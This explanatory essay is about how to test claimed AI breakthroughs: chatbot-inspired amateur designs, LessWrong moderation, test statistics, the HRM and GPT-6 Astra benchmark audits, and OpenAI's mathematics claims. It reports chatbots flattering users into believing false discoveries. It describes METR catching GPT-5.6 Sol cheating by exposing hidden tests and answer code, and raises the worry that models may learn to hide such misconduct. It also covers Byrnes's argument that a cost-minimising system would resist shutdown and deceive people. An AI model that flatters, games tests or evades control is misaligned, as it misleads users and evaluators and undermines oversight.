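Chatbots have made the recipients' job harder by helping people write convincing accounts of discoveries that aren't real. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, explains how this happens. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which makes it very good at guessing what a writer is like from small clues. They then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, so it learns to give answers they like. Someone who asks excited, leading questions about a theory tends to get excited answers. The post quotes a Reddit user whose partner believed that he was using ChatGPT to create the world's first truly recursive AI, and that he was now a superior human.

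According to the post, a chatbot's praise is almost worthless as evidence. Its author found that models approved of anything above three out of ten for coherence, while a model told to be brutally honest attacked everything. If a chatbot praises 99% of good designs and 98% of bad ones, its praise barely changes the odds that a design is good. This judgement applies to models available in mid-2025, and newer ones may be better critics.

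Chatbots can also hurt authors whose ideas are good. A paper written with a chatbot's help reads much the same whether its idea is valuable or worthless. People who have read dozens of worthless papers stop reading when they recognise the style.

LessWrong gets many of these papers. In *Raemon's Shortform*, the site moderator Raemon estimated in 2025 that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive" process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague counted a recent average of about eight a day, up from less than one. Another user spent 20 minutes checking whether chatbots were sending these people to LessWrong, and every chatbot he tried listed the site among places to post.

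### Three checks before asking anyone else

A LessWrong user called eggsyntax wrote a companion post, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot. One warning sign it lists is that the chatbot confirmed the breakthrough in a long conversation, or with its memory of earlier chats turned on. The chatbot may also have written some of the code or mathematics, called the user brilliant, or treated the user's doubts as proof that the idea is valid. Another sign is that the user has never published peer-reviewed research in the field. The idea often combines several subjects, uses invented terms and relies on words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "quantum".

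Some of these signs would fit almost any outsider with an AGI design. A program that rewrites itself is recursive by definition, and most amateurs have published nothing. The signs about the chatbot's behaviour are more informative, because they show that the author's confidence may have come from flattery. But eggsyntax adds that a chatbot's involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

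The first check is to give a document describing the idea and its evidence to a leading chatbot that has never discussed the idea. The author should turn off memory and personalisation, and decide in advance how much weight to give the answer. eggsyntax supplies a prompt for asking whether the project is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and how closely the project resembles the work of people who have fooled themselves. The prompt omits that the user wrote the document, because chatbots often validate people's own work instead of criticising it. Authors who get a critical answer should not show it to the chatbot they first discussed the idea with, which will probably argue against it.

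An author or reviewer who uploads the design to a chatbot for criticism may be handing it to a company that could build it. The author could instead run a model with downloadable weights on a home computer, though it may be a weaker critic.

The second check is an experiment. The author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs a test that could prove it wrong, and preregisters the prediction and the analysis method, recording both before collecting any data. If the full experiment would cost too much, the author should narrow the hypothesis until it is testable. The author with the game-learning prototype might name 20 unfamiliar games, the existing method she will compare the prototype with, the number of runs, and the result that would count as failure.

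Preregistration matters because an author can otherwise keep repeating a test until the design passes. If a design that doesn't work passes by luck 1% of the time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in 50 tries. A reader who sees only the successful run would greatly overrate the design. An author who wants to keep the prediction secret for now can publish a cryptographic hash of it.

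The third check is feedback from other people. The author states the hypothesis as briefly and clearly as possible and links to the fresh chatbot's evaluation, the preregistration, the raw data and the analysis. One sentence on why the result matters is enough, since readers take long claims of importance as a bad sign. At this point, eggsyntax recommends sharing the work publicly and politely asking for feedback. This is sensible for most science but leaves out the hazard check, so someone with an AGI design could send the same page privately to the three safety organisations.

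A commenter, Charlie Steiner, called the second check the weakest part of the post because it sets too narrow a standard for science. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, and find simpler ways to derive an existing theory's predictions. One person can propose an experiment and leave others to run it. Steiner would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. He worried that people who believe they have made a breakthrough would see the stricter standard as a trick to win the argument.

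The post's author agreed with most of this, but feared that people fooled by a chatbot would use a looser standard as an excuse not to test their ideas. Another commenter replied with the example of Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, which was valuable immediately because it explained so many existing observations.

Steiner is right about science in general, and a design for AGI can contain a useful theory without any experiment. But the claim that a design will produce AGI is a prediction, and a stranger who makes it without testing any part of the design leaves all the testing to readers. Steiner himself thinks the stricter steps are a great way for an underdog to win over sceptical scientists.

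The commenter who mentioned Darwin had recognised their own project in the list of warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". They had written to experts, who never replied, and didn't want to post their ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. They decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would at least have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it.

### How LessWrong filters new posts

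LessWrong's moderators check a new user's first submission before it appears. They have little time for each one, so *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* suggests that newcomers explain in about three sentences whom the post is for and what its main point is, with their best piece of evidence if possible. Raemon said in 2025 that the team typically had about 30 new users to review each morning and probably rejected more than three-quarters of them for poor AI-generated writing.

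LessWrong's rules on AI-assisted writing have become stricter for newcomers. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) let established users publish text they had written with AI if they had substantially improved it and could vouch for all of it, and suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words. A later note bars first-time writers from including any AI-generated text.

The moderators replaced most of this policy in 2026. According to *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, authors must now put AI-generated text in labelled blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. This applies to established users too, and the moderators planned to lower the threshold. People can still use AI for research, light editing and word-for-word translation of their own writing. Moderators are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that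 is mostly labelled AI text.

The moderators' reason is that readers take a post as a statement of what its author believes. If someone asks an author why he is so confident of a claim, he may have to admit that a chatbot wrote it and that he isn't confident. A safety researcher assessing an AGI design needs to ask its author how the parts work, and an author who can't explain a component probably can't say whether it would be safe.

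One user objected that the rules require people first to do good research with AI and then to persuade readers to look at it despite the label. A moderator replied that the quality of the rejected posts justified the rules. In *A letter to the editor*, a newcomer who had looked through those posts was surprised at how many there were.

LessWrong publishes the posts it rejects, so anyone can read them. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that this lets users catch the moderators' mistakes. That is a good safeguard, but it leaves rejected designs on the open internet. An author who submits a design in the hope that moderators will stop it if it looks dangerous has misunderstood what they do.

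The posts have also become harder to judge. Eight months after the original estimate, Raemon reported fewer posts about "awakened" chatbots and more about machine-learning experiments that people had spent months on with ChatGPT. These posts use the right technical terms and look plausible at a glance, but usually don't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. Precise technical details are now a weaker sign of a serious author, because a chatbot can supply them. A recipient can still ask for the logs and code, or choose a new test for the system.

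### How much a passed test proves

Even a good test leaves a lot of doubt when very few designs work. Suppose one AGI design in 100,000 works, and a test passes 90% of working designs and 1% of failing ones. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a design works by 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. In the table, ten million designs take the first test, and those that pass take further tests, each independent of the others.

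| Tests passed | Working designs left | Failing designs left | Chance that a survivor works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| One | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Two | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Three | About 73 | About 10 | 88% |

A design that has passed one such test is still very unlikely to work, though its author might feel almost certain that it does. The test wrongly passes only 1% of failing designs, but there are so many failing designs that the ones that pass outnumber the working designs by more than 1,000 to one. A design that passes three times deserves very serious attention.

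All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting chance. If only one design in ten million works, a design that passes three tests has just under a 7% chance of working.

The result also depends on the tests being independent. If all three use the same faulty scoring program, a design that wrongly passes one will pass them all, so the second and third passes add nothing and the chance that the design works stays at 0.09%. In a less extreme case, a design that doesn't work but has passed one test might have a 50% chance of passing each later one, while a working design still has a 90% chance. Three passes would then raise the chance that the design works to only about 0.3%.

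Asking three chatbots to read the same document is a much weaker check than it sounds, because they have learned from similar text and may all miss the same error. A better set of checks might be a mathematician's review of the algorithm, a preregistered trial on unfamiliar games, and a trial that an outside evaluator designs and runs.

Even those tests would not show whether a larger version would become an AGI. To find out, evaluators would have to test different abilities in progressively larger versions and see whether performance keeps improving. Building each larger version would also bring them closer to the danger they are trying to assess.

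### Assuming that the design works

Safety researchers can assume that a design works and ask whether the resulting system would be safe. This analysis needs no experiments. If researchers find a serious danger, people have a reason not to build the system, even if they disagree about how likely it is to work.

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is a good subject for this kind of analysis. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted it in 2022 on OpenReview, where other researchers could comment. He called it a position paper, and it describes an architecture without showing that a complete system works.

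In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a series of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then gives each predicted state *s* a number:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

The actor looks for the series of actions with the lowest total cost. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

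*IC* is the intrinsic cost, which the designers build in and the system cannot change by learning. Its role is like that of pain and hunger in animals. *TC* comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost so that the system can avoid trouble further ahead than it plans in detail. The intrinsic cost therefore determines what the system ultimately tries to do. LeCun suggests that it could include terms for curiosity, keeping a full supply of energy, avoiding danger, and empathy, with the empathy term lowering the cost when nearby people are happy. He fixes the intrinsic cost in advance to keep the system from drifting into bad behaviour.

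Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, published a critique of LeCun's architecture on LessWrong in 2023. He concentrated on the intrinsic cost and left aside whether the rest of the architecture would produce powerful AI. LeCun had briefly suggested what the intrinsic cost might contain but had not given an exact procedure for calculating it. Byrnes argued that nobody yet knows how to write one that would reliably make a highly capable system controllable or kind. He expected a system built on the paper's suggestions to have reasons to escape human control, gain power and deceive people.

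The danger is that the system searches for the plan with the lowest cost. Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost rises when its battery runs down and falls when it detects smiling faces. Its designers expect it to charge itself and be pleasant to people. But a capable planner might find that it can keep its battery full more reliably by stopping anyone from unplugging it, and that drugging people makes them smile more than being pleasant does. Fixing the intrinsic cost in advance would not help, because the robot would be pursuing exactly what its designers had written down.

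LeCun has answered such worries in general terms in talks and interviews. He expects engineers to build guardrails into an AI's objectives and improve them through experience, much as they made jet engines reliable. That approach is reasonable for faults that appear in weak systems and do limited damage. It is less reassuring for a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction. Neither man can tell from the diagram which kind of fault to expect, because that depends partly on how suddenly the system becomes capable.

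Byrnes's critique still gave readers useful information about an unbuilt system and identified the part that needs the most work. In the expected-value model, readers can use an analysis like this to help estimate *h*, the harm, without estimating *p*, the chance that the design works. But it can't show that a design is safe, because the critic may overlook a danger or the builder may change a component. It also depends on the author having explained what the system would try to achieve. Many amateur designs describe memory, reasoning and self-improvement in detail but hardly mention goals, which leaves a critic with little to analyse.

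### Whether outsiders get a fair hearing

LeCun's reputation probably helped his paper get such a careful reading. An unknown author with the same diagram might have received no reply, and the advice to approach researchers through acquaintances favours people who already know someone in the field. Critics say this kind of triage would miss a real discovery by an outsider.

A safety organisation that ignores outsiders' designs may well miss most of the ones that would work. Suppose, for illustration, that a design by an established researcher is 100 times as likely to work as an outsider's, but that outsiders submit 1,000 times as many. Outsiders would then produce ten times as many working designs as established researchers, or about 91% of the total. But reading all the outsiders' designs would take 1,000 times as long. It is therefore sensible to use credentials to decide what to read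 first, but not to reject everything else.

Asking for evidence is fairer, because an unknown author can run a preregistered test or send training logs. It still favours people who can afford computing power and have enough training to design a good experiment. It also disadvantages authors who stopped before running their program out of caution, though a safety organisation would presumably most like to encourage them. Organisations could partly correct for this by spending a few hours a month on randomly chosen designs they would otherwise ignore. At two hours per design, they would be very unlikely to find one that works, but they would learn whether their quick checks were rejecting anything good.

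If a safety organisation misses an outsider's discovery, somebody else may find it later, and with AGI the delay might even be welcome. But the organisation loses the chance to prepare and its influence over what the author does next. In *Shall we bite the apple?*, the programmer began to consider publishing after governments and companies ignored him. A researcher can reply in a few minutes to say which evidence is missing, which gives the author a reason to run a small test before posting the whole design to get attention.

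## How claims by companies and laboratories are tested

Companies get attention much more easily than unknown authors do. When a laboratory announces a breakthrough, millions of people may hear of it before anyone outside the laboratory has checked it. But outsiders can often test the claim more thoroughly than a conference reviewer would, because they can run the system on problems its developers have never seen.

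### A brain-inspired design

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research laboratory in Singapore, posted a preprint about the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They described its design as inspired by the brain, with one module that plans slowly and another that quickly works out the details. They reported that it solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM had 27 million parameters, very few by current standards, and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles. Posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views.

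ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, checked the claim by running HRM on 100 puzzles that are not available online. Its write-up, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM solved 32% of them, and 2% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set.

ARC Prize concluded that it had approximately reproduced the result, and called it impressive for such a small model. The nine-point drop does not show that Wang's team exaggerated. ARC Prize had not matched the public and hidden puzzles for difficulty, and it would have expected a score of about 10% or less if HRM had simply been fitted to the public ones. Chance also affects a score based on only 100 puzzles, and the 95% interval around 32% runs from about 24% to 42%, which just includes the original figure.

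ARC Prize found less support for Wang's explanation of the result when it ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes.

| Part of HRM | What ARC Prize tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The two modules | An ordinary transformer of the same size | It came within about 5 points of HRM |
| The refinement loop | One round of revision instead of none | The score rose by 13 points |
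| Practice on other puzzles | Training only on examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles | The score fell from 41% to 31% |
| Altered copies of each puzzle | 300 copies instead of 1,000 | The score was close to its maximum |

HRM's two modules, the advertised idea, added little. A transformer performed nearly as well without any tuning, and HRM's remaining advantage may partly reflect the extra computing power it used. The refinement loop, which feeds the model's draft answer back in so that the model can revise it, mattered much more, but the preprint had described it only briefly.

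HRM also relied heavily on training with the worked examples from each evaluation puzzle. This was not cheating, because the training data never included the answers it had to produce. But HRM identifies each puzzle by a code and can attempt only puzzles whose codes were in its training data, so it is a much less general reasoner than the 41% score might suggest.

Later research supports ARC Prize's finding. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites ablations by two other teams and treats it as established that the two modules are not the main reason for HRM's performance. HRM was still valuable, because Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built on it to make the Tiny Recursive Model, which according to ARC Prize solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with about a quarter as many parameters as HRM.

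ARC Prize's two scoring runs cost about $350 in total, not counting staff time, a small sum for testing a claim that had reached millions of people. At the time of the audit, though, ARC Prize verified custom-built systems like HRM only if they were open source, so an author worried about misuse would have had to publish a dangerous design to find out through this process whether it worked.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

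ARC Prize tests commercial models through the companies' own servers, so it can score them without seeing how they work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

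The difference comes from the harness, the software around the model during the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

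| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both headline scores are accurate. The standard one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all the models play under the same conditions. The adapter score shows what Astra can do when people use it as OpenAI intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is true only with the adapter. The 99.9% was the best of six adapter results, but that hardly matters because the worst was 96.7%.

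News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that only Sol's score came from the standard harness, and notes that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, which is still a large improvement, but the mismatched comparison made it look like 13 times.

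OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level under the standard conditions. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. People remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, so a test that discards a model's earlier reasoning may partly measure how well the model takes notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under the standard conditions. It now reports both scores with clear labels, which seems the best solution.

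### Whether AGI has arrived

After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. In the coffee test, it must make coffee in a house it has never seen, and in the employment test, it must do ordinary human jobs. The society found relevant evidence for several parts of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. It noted that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

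Combining the achievements of several systems can make it seem that one system has all their abilities. For example, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Many people might have credited the model Astra, but OpenAI says a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra helped check it.

ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize therefore had to give up its pre-launch expectation that AI systems would need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve.

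Gary Marcus, who had criticised "Sparks of AGI" in 2023, answered Huang by pointing to ten very different tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They had said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of general ability.

A similar argument had taken place earlier in the year. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment claiming that AI already had human-level intelligence, and critics published a response. People can agree about every test result and still have this argument. A test can show whether a robot controlled by Astra can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but whether a system that fails can still be an AGI depends on the definition.

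Asking each side what result would change its mind is one way to separate the two kinds of dispute. Marcus has at least partly answered, so someone could test a system on his ten tasks and reduce the disagreement. Brockman and Huang named no result that would show they were wrong, so outsiders can test particular abilities but not the claim itself.

### Ten Erdős problems

Claims about mathematics should be easier to settle, because a proof either works or doesn't. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, said on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Erdős problems are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online.

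The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was quickly refuted. Bloom explained that he marks a problem as open when he personally does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

Checking the proofs would not have exposed this error, because the solutions could be sound even though GPT-5 had not discovered them. It took someone who knew the list and its history to notice. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding the solutions in the literature. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought at the time that searching scattered literature was AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

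### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A year later OpenAI made a much larger claim, and this time it published the proofs. On October 6, 2026, it released 722 manuscripts written by an unnamed internal model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described them as raw research data and warned that some could contain errors.

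Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

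Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but that figure counts only mistakes that somebody had already noticed. An expert who needed a week for each manuscript would take about 15 years to read them all. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the others contain errors, possibly serious ones.

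Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in 11. A reader who sees only the successes can't tell which kinds of problem the model fails to solve, or how often it produces a convincing but wrong proof. Some mathematicians suspect that the model wrote many of the questions itself, because they are so specific that nobody at OpenAI seems likely to have thought of them. If so, some of the problems may have been "open" only because nobody had tried them.

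According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on how to release the work had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it did not publish the prompts or name the model. Without the prompts and the model's name, outsiders can check a proof but not how the model produced it.

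### What a Lean check guarantees

The computer checks use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so it would reject a step that depended on a sign error. If Lean accepts the whole proof, with no skipped steps and no extra assumptions, the theorem in the code is almost certainly true.

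But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. Suppose a careless definition limits a theorem to numbers that are both greater than 1 and less than 0. Lean will accept it, because no such numbers exist to contradict it. An expert still has to read the definitions and the final statement, although that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

The written proof can also be wrong when the code is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof deliberately used the wrong factors, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT produced a valid Lean proof by using the correct factors. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation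 might have thought the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The paper bounds the roughness of one function using four extra derivatives of another, while the matching Lean code needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They say the Lean check can't show that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

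*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. This would be good news for anyone who only wants the answer, but mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's methods still have to check them by hand.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate all mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts and does not prevent careful people from checking a particular translation.

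Lean can't check originality either. Scientific American reported that a result by Astra was less original than it first appeared, because the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. In the Navier–Stokes case, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. People would have to settle that dispute with records of who knew what and when.

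OpenAI announced three more results on October 26 and involved outside experts earlier. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how quickly an algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will examine the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. They have a particularly strong reason to look for mistakes. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean code at their request, so others can check them too.

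OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it has kept this 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Checking first is sensible, but OpenAI could have waited to announce the result as well, since nobody else can check the claim until the proof appears.

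### Three answers from one evaluation

Skilled evaluators with good access can also end up unsure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The result depended on how METR treated cheating.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
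|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Ignored those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

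Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a problem. Counting them as failures may underrate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for stolen answers. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

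METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment partly on the general trend in AI and partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent evaluator relied to some extent on the company it was evaluating.

OpenAI had given METR access that the public does not get, including Sol's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says it understood that the team would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator who refused such terms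 could write more freely, but would have much less information to work with.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it.

The tests may also be faulty. If the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on ten questions, a system that solves every problem correctly scores 90%, while one that copies the key scores 100%. An evaluator who trusts the key would wrongly rank the second system higher.

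### Believing too much or too little

Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, thought some of OpenAI's manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. But if Sutherland is right, most of the collection is correct or fixable. People read the manuscripts, like LeCun's paper, partly because of who released them.

Readers should decide how sceptical to be based on what they plan to do. If a first look at a proof takes an hour, and missing a correct proof would lead other people to spend 1,000 hours repeating the work, it is worth looking whenever the proof has more than a one in 1,000 chance of being right. A student who plans to spend three years building on the same proof should want it to be very likely to be right.

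Low scores can mislead as much as high ones. Changing two settings tripled Sol's score, so its result on the standard harness was well below the limit of its ability. Evaluators who want to know how dangerous a system could become should therefore test it with the best tools its users are likely to have, even if that makes it harder to compare with other systems.

Believing a false claim of AGI or dismissing a true one could do great harm. A laboratory may cut its safety work to catch up with a rival that it wrongly believes has succeeded, and a government may lose its best chance to prepare if it dismisses a true claim. Officials can act before they decide whether a claim is true, starting with steps that would do little harm if it were false, such as having an outside team test the system under conditions that the company did not choose.
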